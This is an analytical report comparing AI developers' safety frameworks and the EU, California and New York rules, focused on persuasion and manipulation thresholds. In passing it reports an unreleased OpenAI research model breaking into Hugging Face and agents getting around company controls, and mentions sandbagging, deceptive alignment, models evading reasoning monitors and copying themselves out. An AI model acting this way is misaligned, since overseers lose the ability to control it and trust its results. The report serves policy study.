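Google's framework allows the open release of a model that has reached a critical threshold if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is consistent with the framework's aim of preventing harm, since secrecy is only one way to do that. Open release lets outside researchers study a model closely and small companies adapt it cheaply. But Google doesn't explain how it would weigh such benefits against, say, a greater risk of a biological attack, so the exception could be narrow or very wide.

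OpenAI deals with open release mainly through testing. It treats publishing an existing model's weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment. Its testers should also try to retrain the model for harmful purposes, because outsiders will be able to. If the retrained model still stays below the threshold, there is much less reason to protect its weights. But someone may later find a better method than the testers used, and a company can then add safeguards to a model on its own servers but not to copies people have already downloaded.

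Open models also reduce what other companies gain by protecting theirs. Google says stronger security has limited benefit when a less protected public model has similar abilities. For instance, if the open model GLM 5.3 really is as capable as Mythos 5, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

When a closed model is ahead of open ones, protecting its weights delays wider access to its capabilities until an open model catches up. If that takes six months, software companies can use the time to find and fix many of the flaws the model could exploit. The delay is much less useful against a new pathogen, because nobody can start developing a vaccine before knowing what the pathogen is.

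## Persuasion and manipulation: dropped by OpenAI, added by Google DeepMind

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, where it had been one of four categories since 2023. On September 22, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. The two companies were considering much the same technology and disagreed mainly about the criteria for including a risk.

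### OpenAI's five criteria

The update that removed persuasion also introduced five criteria. OpenAI makes a danger a Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds, only if it meets all of them:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path to severe harm that runs through frontier AI.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
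- **Severe.** A plausible threat model reaches the framework's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of 2021, at least not at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible measure would stop it.

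OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired the criteria. OpenAI did not publish an assessment of persuasion against each one. It wrote only that its own framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

### Persuasion, criterion by criterion

Persuasion meets the first criterion because there is a plausible path from it to mass death. During an epidemic, for example, a group could use a model to talk millions of people out of taking a vaccine. This path is less direct than the one from a pathogen to an outbreak because it depends on the decisions of all those people, who also hear from relatives, doctors and journalists.

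Persuasion is in one way easier to measure than help with a bioweapon, because researchers can ask people what they believe before and after they talk to a model, without anyone making anything dangerous. But researchers can't easily tell whether the result reflects the potential for severe harm. A model that shifts opinions about a tax might be useless for starting a riot. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who defended the removal anonymously in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or cyberattacks.

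OpenAI probably thinks persuasion fails the severity criterion, since its short explanation refers to the definition of severe harm. That definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Someone who used a model to swing a national election might do enormous damage without causing any of these, so the definition almost automatically excludes one of the most widely discussed dangers of persuasive AI.

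Persuasion meets the "net new" criterion fairly easily. Propaganda and fraud are old, but the criterion also covers cost and scale, which have changed a great deal. Suppose a canvasser earns $24 an hour and has eight conversations an hour, so each costs $3. A million conversations would cost $3 million and take 125,000 hours. If a model can hold a conversation for one cent, the same million would cost $10,000 and could take place in an evening.

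On the last criterion, the case for exclusion is that opinions usually change slowly and other people can argue back. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this the only technical ground for the exclusion that he could find. He rejects it because people whom a model has persuaded may not want the effect undone, so a remedy could exist but never be used. He has in mind a model like the one in OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. He adds that such a model could presumably convince people that it was not Critical.

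The exclusion is defensible for the models of 2025, which fell short on severity and speed. A model at the old Critical level would meet at least four of the criteria. Measurement would be in doubt, because the model might sway its testers. But OpenAI did not limit the other categories to what current models could do. It wrote in the same document that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cyber, but it tracked those areas in order to be ready.

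### How well the other domains fit

Biological weapons fit the criteria best. A new pathogen could kill millions of people, and nobody could take it back once it was released. Measurement is the weak point, because written tests are a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give. Chemical weapons fit less well, since OpenAI measures the chemical danger only through its biology tests.

Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to measure, because testers can give a model real software and see whether it breaks in. They fit the other criteria less well. Leading state hacking groups could already find and exploit zero-day flaws in 2021, so the new risk is that many others could do it cheaply. The same argument makes persuasion "net new". Victims can also repair much of the damage, so cyber qualifies mainly because people would feel a severe attack at once.

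AI research fits OpenAI's criteria least well. A danger is supposed to be measurable and to have an identified path to harm, but OpenAI calls the acceleration it fears "hard-to-track" and its consequences "hard-to-predict". The harm is also indirect. OpenAI treats some dangers as matters for research because they pose no direct risk themselves but could undermine its safeguards against others. That description fits AI research fairly well.

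OpenAI was still right to keep AI research on the list. Nineteen months later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI research. But OpenAI had to read its criteria generously to keep AI research, and under a similarly generous reading persuasion would have qualified too. The criteria narrow the choice, and the company then decides based on which dangers it judges most urgent.

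### Research Categories

OpenAI has a second list, of Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet all five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and better tests for them and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results from time to time and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI also names a "potential response" for each category:

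| Research Category | What OpenAI might do |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Make it a Tracked Category |
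| Undermining safeguards | Require proof that the safeguards would withstand the model's attempts, if it is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Persuasion is not on this list either, even though listing it would commit OpenAI only to further study. This omission is harder to justify than the removal from the first list. A danger qualifies for this list if it could contribute to severe harm, even if nobody has shown that it is measurable or severe. OpenAI also treats persuasion as part of another category, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people where an attack requires it.

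OpenAI also removed the first framework's category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz connects the two removals, arguing that a company that prepares only for harms it can describe in detail will start too late on the rest. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports both removals, noting that OpenAI had ignored the category for unknown dangers anyway.

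### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's new Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" through interactions with it in certain high-stakes situations, and the likely result would be additional harm on a severe scale.

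Under this wording, a model that changes what people say in a survey but not what they do would not meet Google's threshold. A model that writes propaganda for others to post also seems to be excluded, because the readers never interact with it. OpenAI's old category covered persuasive content whether or not it was interactive. Google's threshold is also limited to misuse, so it does not cover a model that manipulates people without being told to.

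Google's target is narrower than persuasion in another way. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, separates rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. This partly answers the complaint that the category is too vague. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, and few people would want a safety rule to prevent that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. Its author agrees with dropping persuasion and worries little about models that change people's views, but remains somewhat concerned about manipulation and deception.

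Google labels the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only just begun. Google added the risk to its framework while still developing a test for it, so it may have a threshold that nobody can apply with confidence. OpenAI wants a good test before it tracks a risk, which could leave it without a threshold when it needs one.

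Google has set a lower tier for CBRN weapons but not for manipulation, so nothing in the framework applies to a model that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Google's research team ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each participant's attitude to a question, then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group had no contact with an AI model. The second talked to a model that steered them toward a particular answer without being explicitly told to manipulate them, and the third talked to a model that was explicitly told to do so. Afterward the researchers measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on them, and explained what had happened.

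The topics included simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health. Success on one topic did not predict success on another, so a developer can't use one test to measure a model's general ability to manipulate. This supports Google's decision to define the threshold by particular situations. It also supports OpenAI's doubts about measurement, because each new situation needs its own study.

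The researchers separately counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts to measure how often the models tried to manipulate. The models used these tactics most when they were instructed to. Some tactics seemed more likely than others to lead to harmful results, but King says this needs more research.

King warns that results from a controlled setting don't necessarily predict what happens elsewhere. Choosing the wrong supplement is also far from severe harm. No researcher could ethically test whether a model can talk people into violence, so Google has to rely on proxies, as developers do for bioweapons. The team is looking for ethical ways to study more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to test audio, video and AI agents.

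These studies are the basis for the tests Google runs on its models. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company looks at the economic, physical and psychological effects of manipulation, and at damage to society, such as the weakening of democracy. It concentrates on the areas where its experts thought severe harm was least unlikely. OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out damage to society.

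In October 2026 Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon against the manipulation threshold and brought in outside testers, as it did for CBRN weapons and cyber. The manipulation assessment takes up about eleven pages of the safety report, compared with five for the CBRN threshold and two for cyber. But the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse covers only cyber and CBRN weapons. Google has published much more about how it measures manipulation than about how well it could stop someone from using Argon to manipulate people.

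Like Google, xAI tests for harmful manipulation, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes this assessment alongside those for CBRN weapons and cyber.

### Two experiments from 2026

Both companies made their decisions before the best evidence existed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

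This result mostly supports Google's position. It shows that researchers can measure persuasive ability against a demanding human standard, and that AI can change what people do as well as what they say. It also strengthens the case that the danger is new, since a campaign that could once hire only a few excellent persuaders could now have as many as it can pay for. It is much weaker evidence of how severe the danger is, because someone who gives to a good cause after talking to a chatbot has not been harmed, and people may resist much harder when a request is dangerous or plainly against their interests.

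*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a study of 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

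The 1-point result supports OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Many people fear an assistant that slowly and secretly changes its users' politics, and here such an assistant had very little effect in two months. The effect might still matter in a close contest, since moving one point from the leader to the other side would reverse a 50.4 to 49.6 percent vote. But that assumes that everyone uses the same chatbot and that votes shift as much as opinions on one policy did.

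The 21-point result supports Google's case, since its threshold concerns this sort of direct interaction and the effect is large for one conversation. But the result falls far short of OpenAI's old Critical level, and an opinion about economic policy is very different from an act that kills people. Open persuasion is also easier to police than hidden persuasion. Users know what the chatbot is doing and can leave, and a campaign that builds such a chatbot on a developer's model has to instruct the model to persuade, which the developer can look for.

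Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that AI persuasion is weak or impossible to measure. They barely affect OpenAI's argument about severity, because neither measured the kind of harm the company's framework is meant to prevent.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Some critics objected to the standard itself. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context. She said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

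Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned about the timing, saying it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models got closer to posing them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, the level below High. The old rules allowed OpenAI to release a model at medium, so the removal lifted no restriction it faced at the time, only one that a more persuasive model might have triggered.

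OpenAI replies that it deals with persuasion elsewhere. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework is for catastrophic risks and is not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". The Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, forbids using the company's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI also thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and it supports technical standards and state laws that would help people find out where content came from.

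These measures work better against some forms of the danger than others. Investigators can find and close a network of fake accounts. Content labels help against a forged video, but they offer little protection from a chatbot that everyone already knows is AI, and in the November experiment the chatbot that argued openly was by far the more effective one.

Some evidence suggests that a company can make progress without a formal threshold. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, tests whether models will try to persuade someone of a harmful or extreme view when asked. In August 2025, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful topics. The paper finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since improved, while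 Google's have become worse. Google was the only one of the three with a manipulation threshold in its main framework. But the test measures willingness, while the threshold is about ability, so a model could do badly on the test and still be well short of the threshold.

OpenAI's product rules apply equally to all models, however persuasive, and set no threshold above which a model must have stronger protection. If those rules became inadequate, OpenAI would no longer find out through its Preparedness Framework before release.

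OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it maintains for legal reasons. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three capability tiers each for cyber, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", the same word Google uses. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand. If it relies on monitoring, it would learn that a model was dangerously good at manipulation from how people had already used it.

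## The list in law: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Since 2025, the EU and California have specified severe risks that the largest AI developers must assess. Previously, the companies chose which risks to assess. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and one way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

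Both the Code and SB 53 build on the companies' own frameworks. California's legislators wrote in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not every developer reported enough to protect the public. The Code uses the frameworks' if-then logic by requiring each signatory to define risk levels and describe the protections it would need at each one.

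### The four risks in the EU Code

The Code's safety chapter, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN).** A model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or release a weapon.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
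- **Cyber offense.** A model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** A model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

These categories are broader than many of the companies' own. The first includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had left for further research. Self-replication, which the leading companies had dropped or demoted, is one possible cause of losing control. The fourth covers damage to democracy, so a model that swung an election could count even if it caused no deaths or financial losses.

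The EU's criteria also suit manipulation better than OpenAI's do. OpenAI tracks a danger only if its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the Code, a "systemic" risk must come from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility also count towards that classification but are not essential.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's examples include threats to privacy, economic security and the environment, as well as the concentration of power. But each company decides whether such a risk is systemic for its own model, so this duty is much weaker than the duty to assess the four risks.

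For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should be, so two companies could set very different ones for the same risk.

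### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. China's Zhipu.ai is not on the list either, though both it and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments.

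The safety chapter applies to fewer companies than have signed the code, because many signatories don't make models advanced enough for it to cover. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years.

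A company that refuses to sign the Code is still subject to the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to demonstrate compliance another way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

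### AI research and weight security in the Code

The EU Code of Practice lists automated AI research among the capabilities that could be a source of systemic risk, but does not count it as one of the four risks. The Code's definition of loss of control also mentions models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

This placement fits a model that improves itself without people in charge. It fits much less well the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where people and AI were working together. A model used this way could halve the time society has to prepare while remaining fully under control. A signatory might still identify this acceleration as a separate risk, but the Code doesn't require it to.

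The Code makes weight security a separate commitment, as most companies' frameworks do. Each signatory must say which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This description closely matches the attackers in RAND's SL3, so the Code's minimum goal appears stricter than the SL2+ that Google recommends for most of its thresholds. However, signatories may phase in the protections as their models become more capable.

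The Code treats AI models themselves as possible insider threats, since a model might copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage training. Its suggested measures include background checks, isolated environments for running models, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one that people can already download. Each strong open model could therefore exempt some older or smaller closed models.

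### What counts as a catastrophe in California

In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and significant danger that a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
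- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

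The law also sets a baseline for uplift. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore discount a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. This is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI, and it avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each new model release.

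### Cyberattacks directed by people

Most human-directed cyber misuse falls outside California's definition. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into hospital networks, and gang members choose the targets, read the results and approve each step. Even if more than 50 patients died, the attack would not qualify as a cyberattack under the definition, because people supervised the model. If a gang member instead gave the model a goal and left it to do the rest, the attack probably would qualify, though a court might have to decide how much supervision is "meaningful".

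The law treats weapons differently, since a model only has to help a person make one. It doesn't explain why. Its opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" without this restriction, but the narrower definition determines companies' duties.

The restriction excludes much of what developers worry about. SB 53 fits the autonomous attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold fairly well, but it often doesn't fit the High threshold, which is about helping attackers work at greater scale. The EU Code avoids this gap because it covers models that make cyberattacks easier for malicious people.

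SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation or automated AI research. It does cover theft by false pretense, so a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in a single incident without human supervision could meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### Weight security, internal use and penalties in SB 53

The law's main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies, including Meta.

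Each company must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security. A company does not have to report a theft to the state, even one by a foreign government, unless it leads to death or injury.

SB 53 goes further on internal use than many of the early frameworks did. A company must:

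- review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company
- explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses

These duties address the kind of danger seen when OpenAI's unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face, but that incident may not have been reportable under SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, so the most relevant remaining criterion is whether a model deceived its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but they wrote openly in their reasoning about what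 they were doing.

The developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue. More importantly, a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. It can still weaken the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

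### New York adopts California's definition

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different standard. The bill was meant to prevent events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

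New York's final definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, including the restriction on cyberattacks, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the state also adopted California's revenue threshold. New York cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

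New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration for developers on November 10, 2026, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

### OpenAI's second list

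OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary the EU Code calls for. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The two documents cover different dangers:

| | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
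|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN, with three tiers | Biological and chemical only |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | Only without meaningful human oversight | Three tiers | High and Critical |
| Loss of control | Covered | Covered | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Parts of it, as Research Categories |
| AI research | A source of risk, and part of loss of control | Not named | Part of loss of control | High and Critical |
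| Manipulation | Covered | Not named | Covered, with no tiers | Removed in 2025 |

OpenAI uses the same four legal categories as the Code and repeats some of its wording. It takes its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from California's SB 53. Its definition of loss of control adds SB 53's list of serious crimes to the Code's description of a model that people can't direct or shut down.

OpenAI's second and third tiers for cyber and CBRN closely follow High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. The tiers for loss of control are newer. At the second of these, a model can do long and complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. A model that greatly sped up AI research but couldn't evade detection could therefore be High in the Preparedness Framework without reaching that tier.

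OpenAI's public document doesn't seem to meet all of the Code's requirements. The Code requires measurable tiers for each of the four risks, but the document has none for manipulation. The Code also calls for at least one tier that the model has not reached. Astra was rated Critical for cyber in September, which puts it at the third cyber tier because Critical and the third tier are worded almost identically, and the May document has no fourth. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since signatories must provide an unredacted version, but outsiders can't check.

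OpenAI also describes its coverage of internal use more narrowly than California's law does. The law covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. OpenAI says its legal framework applies to internal models "in some cases", and only for risks from circumventing oversight.

Anthropic also addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Those documents have to cover dangers that its own policy leaves out, because the policy has no cyber threshold and no longer lists nuclear or radiological weapons.

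### More uniform lists, but two for each company

The laws have made companies' lists more alike in the dangers they name. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess manipulation and loss of control, even if its own experts would have left them out. The Code may also have influenced voluntary lists. Google added its manipulation threshold about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, but the timing is weak evidence that the Code caused the change, and Google attributed it to its own research.

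There is much less agreement about how dangerous a model must be before a company acts. California requires companies to define thresholds but doesn't set any, and the Code lets each signatory decide where to set its tiers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces and can't easily compare them. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without telling them what to choose. This would make comparisons easier, but a company could still set its threshold too high.

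Keeping two documents lets a company track a danger such as AI-accelerated research before legislators recognize it, while the law can require it to cover dangers it would rather leave out. But penalties for breaking a legal framework give companies a reason to put their most demanding promises elsewhere. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule on halting development at Critical, but its legal document has no equally explicit rule.

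It is unclear whether California could penalize OpenAI for breaking that rule. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legal framework, but SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the state might argue the Preparedness Framework counts too. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. OpenAI would therefore take a legal risk by falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework, but probably a much smaller one by openly changing the rule.

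## How the developers' lists compare

No danger appears in every developer's framework. METR compared twelve published frameworks for the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the document, but they agreed much less about which dangers to guard against.

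METR found that the three most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some companies covered self-replication, persuasion or deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing its own.

Nine of the twelve companies are American. The others are Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None is Chinese, although China's Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by the time of the survey, so at least eight of the twenty had promised a framework without publishing one that METR counted.

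### Twelve developers and seven domains

The rows for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the table below describe the framework versions in force in December 2026. The other nine rows describe the versions METR surveyed a year earlier. "Research only" means OpenAI studies the danger but has set no threshold for it.

| | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Autonomy or misalignment | AI research | Manipulation | Weight security |
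|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Research only | Yes | Research only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Magic | Biological only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
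| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| G42 | Biological only | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Malware only | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Developers covering it** | **11** | **5** | **9** | **6** | **6** | **2** | **11** |

Biological weapons and weight security can fairly be called an industry standard, and cyber nearly so. AI research is on only six of the lists, or half. It ranks among METR's three most common threats partly because METR counts self-replication and deceptive alignment separately. This report combines those two in one column, which also totals six.

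Only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic cover all three of the threats METR identifies as most common. Google is the only one with a "yes" in every column.

The totals are lower if they include only companies that set capability thresholds, which define how capable a model must be before the company acts. METR reports that Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set none. Without those three, nine companies cover biological weapons, eight cover cyber misuse, six cover AI research, five cover autonomy or misalignment, and one covers manipulation.

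By contrast, the three companies whose frameworks came first, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all cover AI research, but only OpenAI and Google have a cyber threshold. They may all cover AI research because it is a more immediate concern for companies whose own models already do some of it. A company that mainly adapts or sells less advanced models has less reason to worry that its models will speed up the whole field.

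A single developer's revision can change several of these totals. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite lowered the totals for cyber and for radiological and nuclear weapons by one each, and raised the total for autonomy or misalignment by one. The cyber change is smaller than it looks because, as GovAI points out, cyber had never been a formal category at Anthropic. The table may understate what xAI does, since its system card for Grok 4.20 includes a test for manipulation.

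### Scenarios, benchmarks and everyday harms

**Meta** starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. This could happen if a small group became able to carry out complex laboratory work consistently. A second outcome involves highly skilled groups and more dangerous known agents, and a third involves new agents.

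Meta's scenarios give testers a specific question to answer. They also cover a case that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds miss, in which a model helps experts make a known weapon. But a danger outside the scenarios has no threshold, and Meta has written scenarios only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. On a strict reading, a Meta model that could guide an attack would, oddly, not reach the threshold if a rival's model could guide the same attack, because neither model would be unique.

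**xAI and Magic** rely much more than the others on numerical benchmarks. When a limit is a published number, outsiders can check whether a model exceeded it, and the company has less room to explain the result away. But a score depends on how hard the testers try. If the limit is 50 percent and a model scores 45 percent with simple prompts and 60 percent with better tools, the company could truthfully report either result. METR lists seven companies that say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities, and neither xAI nor Magic is among them.

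In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying fixed tests in advance, saying they might miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. By 2026 it had found even its written capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its judgments are now more flexible and harder for outsiders to check. A fixed number is probably most useful as a point at which a company must investigate further, which is how OpenAI uses its warning levels.

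Magic's list also reflects its business, which is developing coding models. METR's survey quotes Magic as naming cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication and "potentially" biological weapons as threats. Magic promised to develop detailed tests for all four before deploying a frontier coding model.

**Cohere and NVIDIA** include harms that most companies leave to other policies. Cohere divides its list into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and results that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation, and adjusts its categories to a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy.

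These concerns make sense for companies whose customers build products on their models. A hiring tool could unlawfully reject thousands of applicants this year, even if it ran on a model far too weak to help with a weapon. Such harms fit poorly into the usual kind of framework because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, which leaves no level of ability at which the danger begins.

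The remaining short lists are more conventional. G42 covers biological threats and cyberattacks, and says it needs new measures for biological design tools, which are AI models specialized for biology. Naver has two broad categories, loss of control and misuse, and gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse.

### The same heading with different duties

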